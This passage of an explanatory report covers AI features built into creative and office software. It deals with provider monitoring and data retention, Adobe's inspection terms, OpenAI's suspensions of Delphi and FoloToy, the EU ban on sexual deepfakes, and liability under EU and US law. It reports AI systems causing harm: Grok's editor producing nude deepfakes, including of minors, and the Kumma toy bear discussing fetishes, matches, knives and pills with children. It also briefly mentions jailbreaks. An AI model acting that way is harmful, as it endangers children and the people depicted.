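| Anthropic, default for Fable models | With Anthropic, at least 30 days | Software by default | Yes |
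| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | On the customer's cloud storage, if it chooses this | Software, then the customer | Yes |

By November 2026, OpenAI's documentation allowed the company, with written notice, to withdraw its promise of zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model. Under one form of this withdrawal, OpenAI's staff may read content that its classifiers have flagged, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. A customer that has promised its own clients that nobody at OpenAI will read their documents should allow for this possibility in its contracts.

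Anthropic's written rules are stricter, but it has relaxed them for now. Its *Covered Models*, as it stood in November 2026, does not allow zero retention in any workspace where the Fable models are available, so a company that wants zero retention for older Claude models apparently has to keep Fable in a separate workspace. However, until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their internal work, and some products built on Claude may offer their business customers the same. Whether a law firm can use Fable this way may therefore depend on what its software supplier has agreed with Anthropic.

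Both new systems send alerts to the customer for investigation. A bank is well placed to investigate an employee's misuse of the model because it knows who he is, what his job involves and whether there is an innocent explanation. The arrangement is weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse, since an integrator that earns money from an abusive feature has little reason to act on an alert about it. OpenAI will still receive the category and severity of each alert, which it can use to decide on enforcement. Anthropic says flags go "directly to the customer" but does not explain in its announcement how much it would learn itself.

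Agencies and other small firms that use AI inside someone else's software will rarely have a say in the arrangement, because the integrator buys access to the model and chooses it. The designer's agency could ask Adobe which arrangement applies to each third-party model in Photoshop, but it could not set up its own storage for Gemini's logs.

### What Adobe may inspect in users' files

Integrators hold users' files as well as their prompts, and in 2024 Adobe's customers objected strongly to new terms that allowed the company to access their content "through both automated and manual methods, such as for content review". Creative Cloud users had to accept the terms before they could continue using their programs. Digital Trends' *Adobe clarifies new AI terms and conditions after high-profile users revolt* reports that some could not even uninstall the software or contact customer support until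 they agreed.

The film director Duncan Jones objected that Adobe had no right to any of the movie he was working on just because he paid for Photoshop. Others feared that Adobe would train its AI on their work or claim to own it. Adobe replied that the policy was years old and that it had only added clarifying examples. But it also said that it had added more human moderation to its reviews of submitted content because of the "explosion of Generative AI", so something had changed, though not what many customers feared.

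Adobe then promised not to train Firefly on customers' content and never to assume ownership of their work. It also rewrote the clause on inspection. According to the new wording, quoted in Thurrott's *Adobe Reiterates It Does Not Train Firefly AI on Customer Content*, Adobe does not review everything customers upload, but may use software, outside companies or manual review to look for illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, and for other abuse, such as spam.

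These promises covered training and ownership better than confidentiality. A director may not want strangers to see an unreleased film, even if it is never used to train AI. Adobe's most useful assurance on this point was that it did not access files stored on a customer's own device. Generative features weaken that protection because Photoshop has to upload part of the picture before a model on a server can edit it, and that part is then open to inspection even if the customer keeps the file on a local disk.

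Adobe's generative AI terms of April 2026 let it screen prompts, uploads and results. Adobe also keeps its Firefly logs for 90 days, three times as long as OpenAI normally keeps its abuse logs. If the police or a victim asked about a fake picture two months after someone made it with Firefly, Adobe might still have the record. Keeping such records is also a risk for customers whose pictures show a secret product.

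### A campaign chatbot and a toy bear

Companies publish little about how they use these powers against each other. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 to trace which organisations in the AI industry supply, fund or work with each other. They identified about 9,700 organisations, but warn that public documents leave out private deals. Outsiders who cannot fully establish who supplies whom are even less likely to learn who has received a warning. The two best-documented suspensions involve OpenAI and small customers. Neither customer made creative or office software, but both had built OpenAI's models into their own products, as integrators do.

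In January 2024, a political group supporting Dean Phillips, who was running against Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination, hired a start-up called Delphi to build a chatbot that imitated his voice. The bot used OpenAI's technology and told visitors that it was an AI. After The Washington Post pointed out that OpenAI prohibited the use of its tools in political campaigns, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account late on Friday 19 January, four days before the New Hampshire primary (Spectrum News, 2024).

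OpenAI said the developer, Delphi, had knowingly broken its rules, including the rule against impersonating people without consent. Delphi said it had believed the bot was acceptable, and apologised. One of the group's founders, a former chief of staff to OpenAI's chief executive, said that after the newspaper's questions he had asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source technology. The replacement stayed online until Delphi disabled it in response to the suspension. OpenAI could not have shut down an open-source model, so taking the bot offline depended on Delphi wanting its account back.

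Delphi then banned all political organisations and individuals from its platform, including those who had nothing to do with the bot. This goes further than OpenAI's ban on campaigning, but a small integrator that has just lost its account has good reason to forbid more than it needs to. A retired politician who wanted a chatbot to discuss his memoirs, for example, could no longer use Delphi, although OpenAI might have had no objection.

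The second case concerned Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. In November 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, reported that the bear had talked in depth about sexual fetishes and explained how to light matches. OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules on protecting minors (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*). FoloToy stopped selling its toys and announced a safety audit.

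The audit lasted about a week. The toys then went back on sale, and Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that FoloToy's website offered customers a choice of models, including OpenAI's new GPT-5.1. The title suggests that OpenAI had lifted the suspension, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. When PIRG asked again for a report in March 2026, OpenAI said that FoloToy was still cut off, while FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1.

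FoloToy may have been advertising a model it no longer had, or it may have opened a new account under another name. It could also have bought access through another company, which OpenAI might not see. OpenAI was in the best position to find out, but did not publicly explain the discrepancy.

The suspension also addressed only part of the problem. Some of the worst advice, including where to find knives and pills, came when the bear was tested with a model from the French company Mistral, which OpenAI does not control. FoloToy had also told PIRG that it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters, according to Futurism (December 2025). An integrator that can switch models in a menu can lose one provider and keep selling the same product with the same weak checks.

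The case of a second toy shows that a provider may know little about who uses its model. In December 2025, Ars Technica asked OpenAI about sexual conversations with a toy that Alilo advertised as using an OpenAI model. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no traffic from Alilo's domain, and was investigating whether the company used its models.

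In all three cases, journalists or campaigners prompted OpenAI's response, rather than its own monitoring. Monitoring may still work in cases that stay private. OpenAI says it runs classifiers to protect minors, and if they led it to close a toy company's account, the public would probably never hear of it. But Kumma's conversations went through OpenAI's servers, and a consumer group testing a few toys appears to have found the problem before OpenAI did.

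It is also unclear how a provider would treat a large integrator. OpenAI could cut off Delphi and FoloToy without losing much money or upsetting many people. If it suspended a company whose software millions of people use at work, it would lose a lot of money and upset many people, so it would have good reason to settle the matter privately. The public cases are therefore weak evidence of how often large integrators receive warnings, or whether they get more time to fix problems than small ones do.

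Providers could learn more before anything goes wrong by asking new customers what they plan to build. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* describes how PIRG signed up for developer access with five companies for its March 2026 report. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how the testers intended to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for children, but PIRG found at least five toys advertised online as running on Gemini.

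RJ Cross, who co-wrote the report, said an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who plans to make a product for children. A developer could lie to stay off the list, but many would answer truthfully, and the company could then buy a few of their toys and test them before a consumer group does.

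## Sexual deepfakes and the duty to build in safety measures

For most kinds of misuse, software companies largely decide how strong their safeguards are. Sexual deepfakes are now an exception in the EU. These are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of a real person naked or in a sexual act. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems made to produce them. The ban also covers ordinary software, such as image editors, if it foreseeably produces sexual deepfakes and lacks reasonable safeguards.

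### How Grok's image editing led to a ban

The ban followed a scandal over image editing in Grok, an AI assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into the social network X. Grok gained the feature in late December 2025. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* describes an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls that users made and shared directly on X. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), users generated thousands of nude images, including some of minors. After an international outcry, X had to block Grok from undressing real people.

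Regulators quickly opened investigations into X under the EU's online platform law, the Digital Services Act, and its data protection law, the GDPR. Neither law specifically bans tools for making sexual deepfakes. The new ban does, but it took effect almost a year after the Grok scandal began, so it can hardly apply to the first pictures.

When the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, before the scandal, it did not include such a ban, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). EU governments added one at the last minute in March, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole package, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*. The European Parliament also insisted on a ban, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to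 thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*.

### What the ban covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds two points to Article 5, the AI Act's list of forbidden practices. Point (ba) covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person "engaged in sexually explicit activities", without their consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material and has no exception for consent, but it allows for defences under national law, for example when the police investigate a crime or a company tests its own safeguards.

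Both points apply in three situations:

- **Systems made for the purpose.** A company may not put an AI system on the EU market if its intended purpose is to produce such material.
- **Other systems without safeguards.** A company may not market a system if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", nobody has to make a "significant technical modification" to get it, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". These must reliably prevent the outcome and correct any misuse that the company observes or hears about.
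- **Use for the purpose.** A deployer, or professional user, may not use any system in order to make such material.

Photoshop would come under the second rule. Adobe did not design it to undress people, but users can try to replace a dress with the same tool that replaces a wine glass, so Adobe could hardly call this misuse unforeseeable. Adobe can still sell Photoshop as long as the program has reasonable safeguards.

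The regulation's recitals, introductory notes that help courts interpret an EU law, give examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A company therefore needs evidence that its safeguards work, though they don't have to be perfect. The recitals do not specify how many failures are acceptable.

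The rule for deployers depends on their purpose. A designer who retouches a swimwear advertisement does not break the rule if the software accidentally produces nudity. She is also allowed to do lawful work with a program that has poor safeguards. But a man at home who uses software to make a nude image from a photograph of his former partner is probably not a deployer, because he is not using the software professionally. The company that supplied the software may have broken the ban, but his own liability would come under other laws.

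### Consent and manipulation

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the particular picture or edit. An actor who agreed to a nude scene has not agreed to let the studio use AI to make it more explicit. If a system is meant for intimate pictures, its provider needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, like the recorded statement that Descript requires before it clones a voice. An ordinary image editor can block all intimate edits, even if the studio has a signed agreement.

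The ban covers less than the word "deepfake" might suggest. The table applies it to pictures of a real adult woman who has not consented:

| Edit | Covered by the ban? |
|---|---|
| Replacing her dress with realistic nudity | Yes |
| Replacing her dress with a bikini | No, if her intimate parts stay covered |
| Drawing her naked as an obvious cartoon | No |
| Brightening an existing nude photograph or changing its background | No |
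| Putting her face on another woman's nude photograph | Probably |

The fourth row follows from the law's definition of manipulation, which excludes edits that neither expose more of the intimate parts nor change the nature of a sexual act. This protects routine retouching, but it also means the ban doesn't cover someone who takes a stolen nude photograph of a woman and uses AI to put her in front of her office. The recitals specifically list changing the background as an edit outside the ban.

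The face swap is harder to classify. On a literal reading, it doesn't increase the exposure of the body in the photograph, which was already naked. But it creates a picture in which a different woman appears naked, and under the recitals the depiction need not match her real body. A court would probably treat it as generating a new intimate picture of her, because face swaps are an obvious way to make a sexual deepfake.

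### Fines

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. If the photo-book company in Lyon had a turnover of €4 million, it could be fined at most €280,000. A company with 400 employees and a turnover of €60 million would be too big for the lower limit and could be fined up to €35 million, more than half its annual turnover. Companies of that size do get the lower limit if they break the rules on AI labels.

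### Who needs the safeguards in an image editor

When an image editor uses its maker's own model, as Photoshop does with Firefly, the maker has the whole duty. Adobe can use every safeguard in the recitals, and it can also watch for repeated attempts and close accounts. If Firefly counts as a general-purpose model, the supervisor would probably be the European Commission's AI Office, which alone supervises most systems whose maker also developed the general-purpose model inside them.

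If the designer switches to Gemini, Adobe still offers the finished feature, so it probably still has the duty. Like the labelling rules, Article 5 applies to AI systems, so Google clearly has to comply for its own Gemini app. It is less clear whether Google has the same duty when it only supplies a model through an API. In practice, each company depends on safeguards that only the other can provide.

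Adobe's policy of leaving harm tests to the owners of third-party models could become a problem here. If an authority asked how Adobe knows that Gemini refuses to undress people in Photoshop, Google's assurances might not be enough. Adobe would be in a better position if it had tried such edits itself on photographs of consenting volunteers and recorded how often the edits succeeded.

The switch to Gemini can also change who supervises the feature. Because different companies make the model and the finished feature, a national authority would normally be responsible instead of the AI Office. When Parliament voted in June 2026, only eight member states had designated the national authorities they needed, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria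 and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Belgium had a draft law, but no date for a vote on it.

A plugin that runs an open-weight model on the user's own computer is the hardest case. The plugin's developer supplies the finished system and so probably has the main duty, even if another company trained the model. A developer who includes a filter but adds a button to turn it off would struggle to argue that the filter is a reasonable safeguard. But a user who retrains the model on pornography has surely made a "significant technical modification", for which the developer should not be responsible.

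Many cases lie in between. A user might delete the line of code that calls the filter, or replace the model file with a version that someone else has altered. Either change takes a few minutes and can remove most of the protection. The regulation does not make clear whether these changes count as significant. When users get around safeguards, the recitals call only for corrections that are reasonable given how the company distributes the system, and they mention open-source releases as an example. The developer could fix the next version but could not recall copies already downloaded.

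Some plugins contain no model and only connect Photoshop to whatever model the user has installed. The plugin's developer could argue that the plugin is not an AI system, and the model's publisher could argue that it never supplied a finished AI system. If the user turns a colleague's photograph into a nude image for his own amusement, it is possible that nobody has broken the ban.

Adobe hosts the plugin but made neither it nor the model, so Article 5 probably does not require Adobe to provide safeguards for them. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission instead used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, on the day the ban took effect, how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. Adobe's plugin store was not among the services asked, but its own rules already forbid plugins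 from generating nudity.

Companies will have to wait for final guidelines on the new bans. The European Commission has published a draft and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Its earlier guidelines on forbidden practices do not cover the new bans, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes. They are also non-binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

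### How British and American law differ

Britain relies more on criminal law. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, introduces guidance for police on new offences covering nudification tools. The offences appear to target people who make or supply tools for this purpose, so they probably would not apply to a general image editor with a weak filter.

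England and Wales also punish people who create the images. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*). Asking someone else to create one is also an offence. Scotland has consulted on similar offences. South Korea goes further, with up to seven years in prison for creating a sexual deepfake and up to three for possessing or watching one.

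In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime, subject to certain conditions, to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI fakes. Websites and apps that host users' content had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal, and they must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not require makers of image editors to filter anything.

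Suppose the photo-book customer who made a fake mugshot of his neighbour had instead made a realistic nude of her. In England, creating it would be an offence even if he never showed it to anyone. Under the American Act, posting it could be an offence, and she could have it removed. In the EU, the new ban would apply to the photo-book company if its software lacked reasonable safeguards, but probably not to him. She could complain to the authorities about the software or go to court, which is more than the companies' contracts offer her, but she would need another law to hold him responsible.

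The British and American approaches depend on identifying the culprit or finding the picture. Safeguards in the software can stop the picture from being made, which matters because copies can spread within minutes of publication. But these safeguards do little against someone who runs an unfiltered model at home, so a country has good reason to combine all three approaches.

### Objections to the ban

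European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the ban in June 2026 together with eight other organisations, including Amnesty International. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) accepts that the harm is real and severe but warns that companies will filter too much. The groups are concerned about the effect on sex workers, consensual adult content and information about sexual health.

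The recitals partly answer this objection. They exclude consensual pictures and medical simulations from the ban, and in them the European Union argues that the restrictions on free expression are proportionate. But the ban does not require companies to allow lawful nudity. Missing a deepfake could contribute to a fine of millions of euros, while wrongly blocking an illustration for a breast cancer leaflet would at most annoy a customer. EDRi is therefore probably right that some companies will block more than they need to.

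The groups also argue that a company should not be liable simply because someone can "jailbreak" its system, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. This is largely the law already, since a company with reasonable safeguards does not break the ban whenever one fails. But under the recitals, companies are expected to anticipate tricks that require no significant technical modification, and many jailbreaks are just cleverly worded prompts. This seems fair, because once a trick has spread through a forum, thousands of people can use it and the company can test for it just as easily.

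Other critics find the ban too narrow. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate quoted by ComplexDiscovery, objects that it protects only identifiable people. A woman whose face is blurred might still be recognisable to her colleagues by a tattoo, and the company's filter could not detect that.

EDRi also objects to how the ban was adopted. Article 112 of the AI Act already provides for a yearly review of the list of forbidden practices, but lawmakers added the ban to a package meant to simplify the Act. EDRi thinks they consulted too little, particularly with the people affected. It also suspects that including a popular ban made it easier to pass a package that weakened other protections.

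The European Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered it through, said in Parliament's *AI Act* press release that nudification apps affect "real people, overwhelmingly women", and that he was proud the ban would apply before the end of the year. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that removing pictures after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

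A longer consultation might have clarified the rules on face swaps and local plugins and given companies time to read the guidelines before they had to comply. But it would probably also have delayed this duty for general image editors, after a new editing feature in Grok had quickly harmed thousands of people. The case for acting quickly was even stronger for dedicated nudification apps, because they have few lawful uses that a hasty ban could damage. EDRi points out that the AI Act still lets European companies develop systems that are banned in the EU and sell them abroad.

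## Who is legally responsible when an embedded feature causes harm

The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes makes it fairly clear that the company offering the finished image editor needs reasonable safeguards. Most other kinds of harm from embedded features have no specific rule. If an AI assistant in office software ranks a qualified job applicant last because of her age, she could blame the employer, the software company or the company that made the model.

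In the EU, the AI Act mainly determines who should have prevented the harm, and other laws determine who pays for it. The United States has no comparable federal law, so courts mostly apply older rules about negligence, discrimination and misleading claims.

### Models, systems and deployers

The AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, while a system is the finished product that people use. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which provides both the GPT model and the ChatGPT system. Microsoft provides the Copilot system but uses OpenAI's model. An organisation that uses Copilot for its work is a deployer.

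Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a company is the provider of a system if it develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name, even if the product is free. An integrator therefore cannot avoid the role by pointing out that it bought the model from another company.

| What the integrator builds into its product | Its role under the AI Act |
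|---|---|
| Its own general-purpose model | Provider of both the model and the system |
| Another company's model, unchanged | Provider of the system |
| Another company's model with small changes | Normally provider of the system only |
| Another company's model with very large changes | Provider of the system and of the changed model |

CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that only some changes make a company the provider of a modified model, under guidance the European Commission issued in July 2025. The rough threshold is a change that uses one third of the computing power that went into training the original. A software company that further trains a large model on a few thousand of its own help articles would use far less.

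Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give integrators documentation on what their models can and cannot do, though some open-source models are exempt. If the integrator's product is a high-risk system, its provider must in turn give deployers instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks. Photo editors and writing assistants are not normally high-risk, so a designer may never see what Google has told Adobe about Gemini's weaknesses.

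### A spreadsheet that ranks job applicants

Suppose the accountancy firm in Antwerp advertises a junior post and receives 140 applications. A manager puts the applicants' details into a spreadsheet and asks the built-in assistant to rank them. She reads the top 15 applications and rejects everyone else.

Software intended to evaluate job applicants is high-risk under the AI Act. Angene (2026) points out in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that it remains high-risk even when a manager makes the final decision, if the tool materially influences her. The Act exempts some minor and preparatory tasks, such as converting CVs into a single format. But according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the exemption never covers systems that profile people. Ranking applicants on their personal details almost certainly counts as profiling.

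Whether the accountancy firm or the software company is the provider depends largely on how the software company has described its assistant. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), high-risk uses would count as part of the assistant's intended purpose if the company presents it as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude those uses. The software company would then be the provider of a high-risk system, and the accountancy firm would only be a deployer.

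Excluding a use in the terms of service does not stop a company from being the provider if its examples or advertising promote that use. For example, the exclusion would not be enough if the terms forbid using the assistant for recruitment but a promotional video shows a manager shortlisting candidates with it.

If the software company has clearly excluded recruitment everywhere, the manager has given the assistant a new purpose. Article 25 of the AI Act then makes the manager's firm the provider of a high-risk system, with much the same duties as a company that sells recruitment software. Schnurr thinks that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk field would "likely" have this effect. It is less clear whether a single afternoon's ranking is enough. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still working on guidelines about responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's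 *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

The partners may not know about any of this. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) believe that most organisations now have unapproved AI agents in use (*Law at the Speed of AI*). They argue that directors ought to know about such use, so ignorance would be a poor defence.

### What the software company owes the firm

Once the firm becomes the provider, the software company is no longer the provider of that particular system. It normally has to help its successor, however. Under the July 2026 text of the law, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this includes:

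- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess whether the system complies
- information about known limitations and the ways in which the system fails
- targeted access for testing.

If the software company has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, it does not owe this assistance to a firm that does so anyway. The exclusion also helps to make that firm the provider.

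| How the software company describes its assistant | Likely provider of the ranking system | Help owed to the firm under Article 25 |
|---|---|---|
| For all kinds of office work, with no exclusions | Software company | None, but the firm is owed a deployer's instructions |
| For all kinds of office work, with high-risk uses excluded only in the terms and promoted elsewhere | Software company | None, but the firm is owed a deployer's instructions |
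| For a narrow task, such as analysing budgets, with no mention of high-risk uses | The firm | Documentation, known failures and test access |
| For office work, with high-risk uses clearly excluded everywhere | The firm | None |

If the Commission keeps its draft wording, the duty to help may rarely apply to general office assistants. A company that excludes high-risk uses will owe no help, and one that doesn't exclude them will probably count as the provider itself. The duty would be more useful for narrower products whose makers never considered recruitment.

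There is a reasonable case for letting companies exclude high-risk uses, because a spreadsheet maker, for example, cannot prepare for every use a customer might invent. Schnurr argues that without such exclusions, duties designed for high-risk systems could spread to ordinary digital services, and some suppliers might stop supplying companies in fields such as medicine.

But the manager needs to know about the exclusion. In its draft, the Commission expects companies to describe limits consistently in their terms, usage policies, sales material and technical documents. It does not specifically ask for a warning in the spreadsheet, which is probably the only place she would see one.

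### Why the firm may be unable to comply

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its data, test its accuracy, keep records, monitor it in use and report serious incidents. The accountancy firm could do some of this. For example, it could take 50 old applications, change the applicants' ages and check whether the ranking changes. But the result would apply only to the model it tested, which the software company might replace a month later. The firm could not examine the training data. If the model came from another company, the software company probably couldn't either.

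Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with companies that supply its models, tools and services. Read literally, this would require the firm to sign one agreement with the spreadsheet's maker and another with a model provider that has never heard of the firm. Schnurr considers it very difficult, if not impossible, to identify and sign an agreement with every supplier of a hiring system that combines several models and data sources. If the assistant consulted an outside website while ranking the applicants, the website's owner would become a supplier without knowing it.

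Schnurr therefore proposes that information should pass through existing contracts, so the firm would ask the spreadsheet's maker, which would ask the model provider. This is more realistic, but Article 25 mostly doesn't cover requests further up the chain, so the firm would depend on what the software company had negotiated. The proposal would also suit large suppliers, because they would owe nothing directly to customers they don't deal with. Microsoft and Apple are among the companies that supported the series in which the paper appeared, although Schnurr alone is responsible for its conclusions.

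Some information, such as details of an unfixed security flaw, is too sensitive to share with every customer. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could give it to a regulator or a trusted third party instead. An independent tester could confirm to the accountancy firm that the model had passed certain checks, without revealing how it works. Article 25 does not currently provide a separate legal basis for this, so companies would have to arrange it by contract or wait for official guidance.

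Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which also introduced the deepfake ban, lets small and medium-sized companies submit simplified technical documentation. This reduces their paperwork but does not help a firm that lacks the information to complete it. The Antwerp partners would do better to forbid staff to rank applicants with the spreadsheet, and to buy recruitment software whose maker accepts the provider's duties.

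### The delay until December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The same package postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament, only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

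Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. A company could therefore release a recruitment tool shortly before the deadline and keep selling it for years without meeting the new requirements. An assistant that moves to a new model every few months would probably lose this exemption much sooner.

Existing law would still apply to the manager's ranking before the delayed AI Act rules take effect. EU equality law already prohibits age discrimination in recruitment, and the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act itself already requires firms to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

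Even after 2027, a rejected applicant will not receive compensation under the AI Act, because it is enforced through orders and fines. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides compensation for only some kinds of harm. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by that date. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or on a remote server. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

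A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after release. A software company could therefore be liable for harm from a foreseeable use even if its terms forbade that use.

The integrator can be liable as the manufacturer of the finished software. The model provider can also be liable, as the maker of a component, if a defect in the model made the product defective. If both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. The companies can agree by contract which of them ultimately bears the cost, but they cannot use a contract to take away the injured person's claim.

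Suppose the assistant built into a home-design program tells a customer that she can safely remove a wall. She removes it, and the ceiling falls and breaks her arm. She could sue the program's maker, the model provider or both.

If a customer is harmed after relying on an embedded assistant's advice about a wall, the companies behind the assistant might argue that it only gave her information. The recitals of the EU's Product Liability Directive exclude information from the definition of a product, so a reader could not use the directive to sue the publisher of an e-book that gave bad advice. The customer could argue that the software itself was defective because it gave a confident answer about a wall it could not inspect. Courts have not yet decided which argument is better.

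She would also struggle to show what went wrong inside the software. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the companies she has sued to disclose the evidence they hold, with protection for trade secrets. If a company does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that her explanation is likely.

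This helps only if someone kept the evidence. By the time a customer with a broken arm finds a lawyer, the model provider may have deleted any logs it kept, though the home-design company might still have its own copy of the conversation.

The directive leaves out much of the harm that creative and office software is most likely to cause:

| What happens | Can the person claim under the directive? |
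|---|---|
| An assistant's bad advice leads to a broken arm | Possibly, if the court treats the advice as a defect in the software |
| An assistant destroys a family's collection of digital photographs | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| An assistant destroys an accountant's client files | No, because the data is for professional use |
| A wrong formula costs a company €30,000 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
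| An assistant reveals an employee's salary | No, because a breach of privacy is not enough on its own |
| An assistant ranks an applicant last because of her age | No, because discrimination is not enough on its own |

The woman whose neighbour made a fake mugshot of her could not claim for losing her job. If she developed medically recognised depression, she might be able to claim for that, but she would have to show that the photo-book program was defective. The company would answer that the program worked properly and its customer misused it. Her case would be stronger if the program had no filter at all, since people can reasonably expect some protection against an obvious kind of abuse.

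The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes such a plugin as a hobby would not be liable under it, but a company that builds the plugin into a paid program could be.

The start date is also hard to apply to programs that change every month. Photoshop 2027 came out in November 2026, before that date. Under the recitals, an update that substantially modifies a program can count as placing a new product on the market, so a major update next year could bring Photoshop 2027 under the directive, though a minor bug fix would not.

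### How American law differs

In the United States, discrimination law applies to an employer that ranks job applicants in a spreadsheet, whether a manager or a model produced the ranking. Software suppliers can face claims too. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California in July 2024 allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that Workday, which supplies applicant-screening software, had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide at that stage whether Workday had discriminated against anyone. The maker of a general spreadsheet would have a better defence because it did not sell its product for screening applicants.

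Other claims often depend on negligence, which is mostly a matter of state law. A company can be liable if it fails to take reasonable care and causes a foreseeable kind of harm. Blycha and colleagues reject the defence that nobody could have predicted what an AI agent would do, which a software company might raise about its assistant. They argue that it is enough that the company could foresee the kind of harm, and that the agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk.

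In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The ruling does not bind American courts, but it would be strange if a company could benefit from a chatbot's work without being responsible for its mistakes.

Negligence law also has limits similar to those in the EU directive. American courts often refuse compensation when carelessness caused only financial loss. A company that lost $30,000 because of a wrong formula would usually have to rely on its contract with the software company, which probably caps the damages it can recover.

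Consumer protection law can help when it is hard to prove how an AI system failed. If a company advertises its assistant as free of bias but has never tested it, a state attorney general can sue over the advertisement. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about safety. The case follows alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's own models and agents, so it may not settle much for a company that only builds a model into a spreadsheet.

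The American approach requires less paperwork from software companies before release, but leaves them less certain about their liability afterwards. An American accountancy firm would not become an "AI provider" by ranking applicants. It could still lose a lawsuit over the ranking, and its supplier might have to spend years in court to find out whether it was also liable.

### Safety frameworks that stop at the model provider

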